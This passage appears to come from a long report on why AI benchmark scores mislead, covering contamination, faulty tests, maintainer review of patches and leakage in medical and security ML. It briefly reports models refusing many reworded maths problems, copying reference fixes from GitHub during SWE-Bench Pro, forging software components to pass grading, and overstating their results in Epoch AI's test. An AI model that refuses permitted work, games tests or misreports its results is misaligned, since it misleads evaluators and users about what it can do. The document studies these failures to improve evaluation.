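The last column shows brittleness, where a model fails because of a change that shouldn't matter. GPT-4o solved the problems just as well with new numbers, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers, yet adding an irrelevant clause lowered its score by 32 points. Some models did better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, but others didn't. Brittleness like this can cause failures in use, since people often include irrelevant details. A developer couldn't have prevented it by removing GSM8K from the training data.

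### Rewording tests on newer models

Newer models' results on such tests vary widely, partly because the tests change different things. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes 13 ways of altering the text of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a version of Qwen3, both smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could wrongly attribute that drop to memorisation or poor reasoning.

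GPT-5.4 did worse on questions with typing errors in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). Keyboard errors lowered its score on PIQA, a test of everyday common sense, from 95% to 79%. Across all the tasks, they lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points when it used its extended reasoning mode, the largest drop of any leading model tested. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because typing errors can make a question ambiguous. The samples were also small, with 100 questions per task.

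In *Brittlebench* (2026), rewording never lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by more than two points, and sometimes raised it slightly. Qwen-32B lost much more on GSM8K, especially when the researchers padded the problems with extra text.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, offer an explanation for why the strongest models often do better. They found that models answer different wordings of a question more consistently when they are better at the task, and concluded that robustness comes with mastery. Part of this relationship is probably arithmetic. If a model gets 95% of questions right in each of two wordings, it can be right in one wording and wrong in the other on at most 10% of them, while a model with 50% accuracy could do this on every question.

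Their finding also complicates using rewording to detect contamination. A weak model's score may fall on reworded questions because the task is hard for it, even if the test wasn't in its training data. If a model is contaminated, its score may still hold up because its training data contained the question in several wordings, or because what it learned carries over to new questions, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

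Current coding agents also do worse on altered tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software work, and updates the scoring tests to match. One change, for instance, is to require lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks, and found that the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%.

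It is unclear how much of these drops was due to contamination, since the altered tasks may be harder and the comparison included no model known to be uncontaminated. Kimi, unlike DeepSeek, had shown signs of exposure to hidden tests from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, but it lost only 2.5 points more. Most of the loss could come from extra difficulty, or from both developers having trained on similar tasks.

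A change is more informative if it can reveal a memorised answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a rule in the hidden scoring tests. The model kept following the old rule. A merely brittle model might make many different mistakes on an edited task, but nothing in particular would lead it to follow a rule it had never seen.

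### Public and private benchmarks

A test should be harder to contaminate if its questions are kept secret. If contamination inflates public scores, the models that benefit most from it should do worse on private tests.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fit this pattern. In 2026 they trailed the best closed models by about four to six months on nine public benchmarks, and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The lag is the typical time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model first matching it.

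But the private tests differ from the public ones in more than secrecy. All three tests of general reasoning in the comparison were private, so open models may lag further on private tests because they are worse at reasoning. Evaluators also often protect private questions by running open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data. Hosting errors can lower a model's score without anyone noticing, which would make open models' lag on private tests look longer than it is.

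The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ruled out this hosting problem when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the open model on hardware it rented and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA Diamond. It had also chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
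| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the American models on the mathematics contest but was far behind on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek reported that the model performed as well as competitors released about two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

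Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in difficulty. CAISI estimates the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each question, δ, by assuming that the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)).

CAISI rates ability on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus should have about three times the odds on any given question. If DeepSeek has a 97% chance on an easy question, Opus should have 99%, which is a barely noticeable difference. The same gap in ability is much easier to see on a hard question where DeepSeek has a 46% chance, because Opus should have 72%.

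Scores for GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's own smaller model, support this explanation. They fall much as DeepSeek's do, from 73% on SWE-bench Verified to 41% on PortBench. Both models also scored 32% on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, even though those challenges came from a public training platform. DeepSeek seems to do worse on harder tests generally, whether or not they are secret. Its win over Opus 4.6 on the mathematics contest needs a different explanation, which might be a strength in mathematics or heavier training on contest problems.

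Another comparison found no benefit from secrecy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how quickly 60 benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. They compared the top score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅, and divided the difference by its estimated standard error, SE:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and saturation = e^(−*R*²).

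Saturation is close to 1 if the leading scores are almost equal, and close to 0 if they are far apart. Nearly half the benchmarks had a saturation of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and benchmarks with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so a single benchmark changes the share of private ones that are saturated by 25 percentage points. Keeping benchmarks private could make a considerable difference to saturation without the effect showing up in so small a sample.

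Saturation also doesn't measure score inflation. A leak that raises every leading model's score to about the same level makes the test more saturated, but a leak that helps only one of them spreads the scores out and makes the test look less saturated. Models can also all reach high scores on a clean test because they have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out.

Their formula also makes large tests look less precise than they are. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as one of 100. If the top model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 86%, saturation comes out at about 0.47, which they class as moderate, although by ordinary statistics the two scores are clearly different. The results support their advice to use larger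 tests and refresh them regularly, but provide little evidence on whether keeping questions secret prevents inflated scores.

### Tasks without an existing answer

Even a private test has an answer key that could leak, but forecasts about next month and unsolved mathematical problems have no answer key yet, so a model cannot succeed on them by recalling the answer.

Forecasting gives the broadest comparison. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) covers a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, with questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. This suggests that AI systems' progress did not come mainly from leaked answers, since the answers to questions about the future could not have leaked.

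AI systems have also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. People working with Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, showing that it is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample was new, so no training set could have contained it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that it is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

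Even when an answer is new, the methods may be familiar. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised a record in the study of elliptic curves from 29 to 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is real progress, and many users would be happy with a model that applies known techniques to new problems. But the result is weaker evidence of how well models would do on tasks for which no good technique exists.

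In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two models that hadn't seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Prior knowledge probably helped them, but they may also have been better researchers, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

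These results are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of reliability. A reader can't tell from a published proof how many other problems the system failed to solve, and mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it. A forecasting team can match professionals on average and still be badly wrong on particular questions. In Epoch AI's test, the models' own reports overstated what they had achieved, so a user who relied on those reports would have been misled even though no answers had leaked.

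## Software engineering, where leaked answers and rejected code can be compared

Programming is the best field for comparing contamination with the other reasons benchmarks mislead, because researchers have examined the same few coding benchmarks for leaked answers, faulty tests, and code that passes the tests but that nobody would want to use.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Open-source software projects keep public lists of reported problems, called issues. A programmer who fixes one submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, usually with new tests that check the fix. The project's maintainers review the patch and, if satisfied, merge it into the official version. In 2023, the benchmark SWE-bench turned 2,294 such fixes from 12 Python projects into test tasks.

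The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests. It solves the task only if its patch passes all of them, both those that failed before the original fix and those that already passed.

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers for each task. OpenAI kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

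In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of these tasks in under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. Current models were therefore probably trained on these projects, including later versions that contain the fixes.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

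By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

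- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and failed correct solutions over details of how the programmer had written them. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features missing from the description. One task came from a patch that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one of them.
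- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for o3. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Brand and Denain had estimated.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. OpenAI published an example for each model but didn't report how many tasks each one remembered, so this part of the audit shows that the models had seen the answers, but not how much this helped them.

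A Django task shows more clearly how a leak can help. Its tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer could solve the problem but fail the tests by choosing another name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that an `edit_only` parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's developers had introduced it in version 4.1. The model still had to write working code, but it already knew the parameter's name.

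This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if the model solved them only because it had seen the fixes, contamination added 6.2 points to its score. That estimate is rough at best. It may be too high, because OpenAI documents the model's memory of the fix for only one of the 31, and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the other missing details from the project's conventions. It also leaves out any ordinary tasks that the model would have failed without remembering the fix.

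Faulty tests lower scores, while leaked answers raise them. An engineer who has never seen these projects and fixes every issue properly, but fails all 82 faulty tasks, would score 83.6%. A model with the same skill that remembers what the tests require in 31 of those tasks would score 89.8%. Both scores understate how well the engineer and the model can fix bugs, and the contaminated score is closer to the truth. But anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the model is better. Narrow tests also make a leak more useful, because knowing an arbitrary name helps only if the tests require that name.

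Other faults raise scores. The grader runs only the test files that the original patch changed, and these may not cover everything a new patch could break. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark can therefore accept incorrect patches.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability, and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

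### Fixes that had disappeared from the code

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much that exposure matters. Developers usually train models on recent copies of popular projects, so a fix that was still in the code shortly before a model's training data ended was probably in that data. The fix is less likely to have been included if programmers had removed or rewritten it by then. Wu and colleagues used this to identify tasks whose fixes were probably not in each model's training data, and compared the model's success rate on them with its score on all 500.

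The clean tasks are harder on average. About 14% of them would take an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the whole benchmark. The last column of the table therefore shows each model's clean score recalculated from Wu and colleagues' counts, with each difficulty level weighted as in the full benchmark.

| Model in the best submission | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
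|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 62.8% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

Wu and colleagues report relative declines, from 42.5% for GPT-4 down to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed. Adjusted for difficulty, the inflation is about 7 percentage points for GPT-4, 4 for GPT-5 and 1 for Doubao-Seed. With fewer than 200 clean tasks, chance could move any of these three figures by five or six points, so the inflation for GPT-5 and Doubao-Seed could easily be zero.

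The method may also miss some contamination. A model may have trained on an older copy of the project that contains a deleted fix, or on a discussion of that fix. All the closed models had also trained on the projects themselves, and the comparison, like any that relies on a clean subset, misses any help from that training that carries over to the clean tasks. But the estimates could be too high if rewritten code tends to be unusually troublesome in ways the difficulty ratings don't capture.

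These results don't fit OpenAI's strongest claim. If recent progress had come mainly from exposure to the benchmark, the difference between scores on all tasks and scores on clean ones should have grown, but it shrank. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark could still track real improvement. However, they used submissions up to October 2025, before GPT-5.2, so their results don't show whether the trend continued.

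*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, but screened it for problems the model seemed to have memorised and left them out of its main score.

### SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed to resist contamination. Its 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which the researchers expected to discourage companies from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks secret and took 276 more from the private code of startups.

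In early runs, leading models that solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified solved about 23% of the public tasks. The new tasks are harder, so the difference isn't clear evidence of contamination. Their reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. Deng and colleagues also limited spending to $2 per task in those runs. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% without it.

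The startups' code allows a slightly better comparison, because models are unlikely to have trained on it. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of those tasks, compared with 25.9% of the public tasks under the spending limit. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%, compared with 22.7%. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of business software, and they didn't match the two sets for difficulty.

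OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at its medium setting under the $2 limit, so some of the rise probably comes from a more generous set-up.

OpenAI published this second audit on 8 July 2026 and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made less than five months earlier. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, 200 were judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions called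 for a single space but the hidden test checked for two.

Such faults should have kept scores below 80%. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier. The other broken tasks, about 25% of all tasks, mostly had faults that can cause a correct solution to be rejected. A model that failed all of those would score at most 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Models must have been passing some of these tasks by guessing the missing details, remembering them or looking them up.

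Some models were certainly looking up the answers. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the correct solution from a project's record of past changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked access to the site, and the other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 of its failures into successes.

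This effect is much larger than any that Wu and colleagues found for leaked training data in recent models. It is also easier to prevent. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs the older benchmark without network access and deletes any project history from after the date of the issue, so that the model can't find the human solution. Hamin and Edelman looked for this kind of copying on SWE-bench Verified and found it in very few logs. The inflation evidently depends on the model and on what the evaluator lets it access.

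Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that audits had flagged. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a colleague who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They also blocked network access and graded each patch on a fresh copy of the project, because some agents had forged missing software components that would otherwise have let them pass.

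Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Faulty tasks had clearly been lowering scores. Of the 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had gone unsolved in the earlier runs, and all the leading systems now solve 15. Dan and colleagues accept that models may still remember the fixes, which were public before these models existed. But the models could no longer copy answers during the test, so the result is good evidence that they can make clearly specified changes in well-known projects, though most users' requests are less carefully written.

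### What maintainers would merge

Code can also pass fair tests and still be of little use. In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

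The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge them on 27%, the adjusted acceptance rate is about 40%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 33 points to 20.

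After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 points lower on average by the maintainers' standard than on the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge, even allowing for strict or inconsistent reviewers. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so the average depends a good deal on which projects and maintainers took part.

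The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- It didn't properly solve the problem in the issue.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Newer Claude models improved partly by making mistakes that were less serious. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in this area.

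Some of these rejections may seem fussy to a user who just wants working code, so METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% ready. Scores were still about half those from the automatic tests.

Each patch in this comparison had two grades, one from the tests and one from a maintainer. Contamination may have helped a model write a patch that passed the tests, but it can't explain why a maintainer rejected that same patch. The 24-point gap therefore comes from the difference between the two ways of grading.

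METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's sample was small and not random. If good patches fail the tests more often than METR found, the true gap is smaller. It would also be smaller if the reviewers recognised some of the human patches, which could have raised the 68% baseline.

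METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, although METR told them that the patches had passed the tests. It also asked them not to mark patches down for lacking new tests.

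The gap looks larger when expressed as the length of task a model can handle. METR estimated the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. These estimates are less certain than the pass rates because few tasks in the benchmark are long. METR also couldn't tell whether the gap was growing or shrinking over time.

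More recent models still have trouble with stricter grading. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses grading criteria meant to reflect whether maintainers would merge the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. This can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. FrontierCode's tasks are larger, and its score is a weighted total of many criteria, with zero for any solution that misses an essential one, so 45.5% is not the share of patches that maintainers would accept. Still, the result suggests that models that pass nearly every test on one benchmark may write code that falls short of professional standards on another.

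### Whether AI saved developers time

A programmer can correct a flawed patch, so even code that maintainers would reject may save work. METR tested whether AI saves developers time in a randomised trial (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

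This result is out of date. A second trial by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate is clearly different from no effect.

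METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up significantly, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

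The first trial measured something different from the benchmark, although it is sometimes taken as proof that benchmark scores were meaningless. A model can solve half of a set of small, well-described issues by itself and still slow down an expert who has to explain a task, wait for the result and correct it. METR suggests that the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' judgement makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. Neither trial tested whether contamination played a part.

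### How much each cause explains

GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in the research on both leaked fixes and maintainers' decisions. After adjustment for difficulty, contamination inflated GPT-5's score by about 4 points and Claude 3.7's by about 6. If METR's average grading gap of 24 points applies to both models, contamination accounts for about a seventh of the inflation and grading gap combined for GPT-5, and a fifth for Claude 3.7. These shares are approximate because the inflation estimates are imprecise and the maintainers judged patches from only three projects.

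Copying answers during the test can change how much contamination matters relative to grading. If a model gained 16 points by copying, as one did on SWE-Bench Pro, and faced the same grading gap, contamination would explain about two-fifths of the total. An evaluator can prevent most of this copying by cutting off network access and deleting the project's later history.

None of these shares includes the shift gap, because METR's maintainers reviewed patches for the benchmark's own issues. A model may lose further points on a company's private code because the code is unfamiliar or the requests are vague. Nobody has measured that loss with tasks of matched difficulty, but if it exists, contamination accounts for an even smaller share of the total gap.

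## Medicine and security, where models passed tests and failed in use

Programs that look for security flaws or read medical scans are often trained for that one task. Researchers train them on part of a dataset and test them on the rest. If the same piece of code or the same patient ends up in both parts, test data can leak into training even if it never appeared on the web. Other researchers can sometimes find the overlap, remove it and measure how far the score falls.

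### Duplicate code and wrong labels

A vulnerability detector judges whether code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually build its training and test data from public records of security fixes. If a fix changed a function (a named block of code), they label the version before the fix as vulnerable, and the repaired version and the unchanged functions around it as harmless.

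Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked several datasets made this way. Some of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data: 12.7% in BigVul, a popular dataset, and 18.9% in CVEFixes. Wrong labels were a bigger problem. Programmers often tidy nearby code while fixing a flaw, and the labelling rule marks all of it as vulnerable. In a manual check of BigVul, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were.

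Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner benchmark, PrimeVul. They removed the duplicates, applied stricter labelling rules, and used the oldest code for training and the newest for testing. In samples they checked by hand, 86% to 92% of the labels were correct.

The table shows how StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, did after finetuning on each dataset. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with recall (*R*), the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

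F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Finetuned on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerable functions missed when false alarms are limited to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 89.6% |

Ding and colleagues warn that the older benchmarks can create a false sense of security, but contamination by exact copies explains little of the fall from 68.3% to 3.1%. Even if StarCoder2 caught every copied function, removing the copies from the BigVul test would lower its F1 by only about 6 points. Near-copies could add to this, because programmers often fix the same flaw in several functions at once, and a random split can put one of them in the training data and another in the test.

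Finetuning on PrimeVul instead of BigVul recovered 15 of the 65 lost F1 points. The other 50 reflect a mix of removed duplicates, better labels, newer code and rarer flaws. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, a smaller share than in BigVul. F1 falls when flaws are rarer, even if the detector is no worse. For example, a detector that catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of harmless functions has an F1 of about 70% if 6% of functions are vulnerable, but about 60% if 3% are.

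The wrong labels create a grading gap, because a model can do well on BigVul by recognising code that programmers tend to change during a security fix, while users want to know which code is dangerous. A stricter scoring rule would have revealed much of the problem without any new data. When false alarms were limited to 0.5% of harmless functions, StarCoder2 missed 69.1% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul itself, despite the duplicates.

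PrimeVul also includes pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. GPT-4 managed this for 12.9% of pairs in 2024. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 of the pairs. The models got between 7% and 18% right.

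Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right and reverse another 25%, but these models rarely reverse a pair. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions 82% of the time. It judged 11.1% of pairs correctly and reversed only 1.9%, so when it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was usually right. Its F1 was nevertheless the highest or joint highest on five of six benchmarks, mainly because it flagged so many functions.

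F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare for a similar reason. *TREAT* (2025) reports an F1 of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on single PrimeVul functions, while *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports only about 20% for the best models, no better than a simple classifier that uses statistics about the code. Claude's accuracy in *TREAT* was 69.5%, so its F1 could not have exceeded about 15% if only 2.7% of the functions had been vulnerable. The test set in *TREAT* must therefore have contained a much larger share of vulnerable code.

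PrimeVul's functions come from public projects, so current models have probably trained on many of them. If so, contamination hasn't been enough to produce good scores on the pairs. The low scores also don't show that these models would be useless for finding flaws in real software. The tests present each function on its own, but many functions are dangerous only because of how the rest of the program uses them.

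Tests of security defences can mislead in a related way, since defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have failed once attackers adapted.

### COVID-19 scans from overlapping collections

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays or CT scans, often with high reported accuracy. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviews 61 of these studies, chosen from 2,212. It concludes that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

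Leaks between training and test data were one likely flaw, because researchers often combined public image collections that had drawn on the same sources. Da Silva, Rezende and Ponti (2022) found problems with duplicates in three major datasets. A survey, *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, judges it highly likely that images overlapped, and notes that none of the studies it covers discussed the problem.

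*Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* deliberately introduced common errors of this kind in experiments on other diseases and measured the effect. Putting data from the same patient in both the training and test sets raised F1 by 21.8%. Preparing the data before splitting it, for instance by adding altered copies of existing cases, raised F1 by 5.0% to 71.2%, depending on the task.

But COVID-19 models could also fail without any leak. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested models trained in the same way as several published ones. The training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from a public collection of images found in scientific papers and on websites, with about 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. The models could therefore use any visual difference between the two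 sources as a clue to the diagnosis.

The models did well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They had partly relied on shortcuts, such as the marker showing the body's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers on a positive and a negative image, the models' predictions shifted accordingly.

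DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether performance dropped because COVID-19 was less visible in the Spanish X-rays. The drop remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Models trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

This drop is mainly a shift gap, since the held-out X-rays were new to the models but contained the same misleading clues. Even the test on Spanish data may have overstated how well the models detect the disease, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets. The researchers therefore think only a minority of the models' original performance came from signs of the disease.

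### Leakage in 17 scientific fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, many of them medical. Together, these papers identified 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a lower bound because most of the 22 papers didn't check the studies' code. The total doesn't show what proportion of research is affected, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors.

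They also define leakage more broadly than contamination. It covers any misleading link between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types, in three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separate. Researchers may have no test set, prepare both sets together, use the test data to choose the model's inputs, or leave duplicates in both.
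- The model uses information it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.
- The test cases don't match the scientific claim. They may predate the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases. A study of autism, for example, excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

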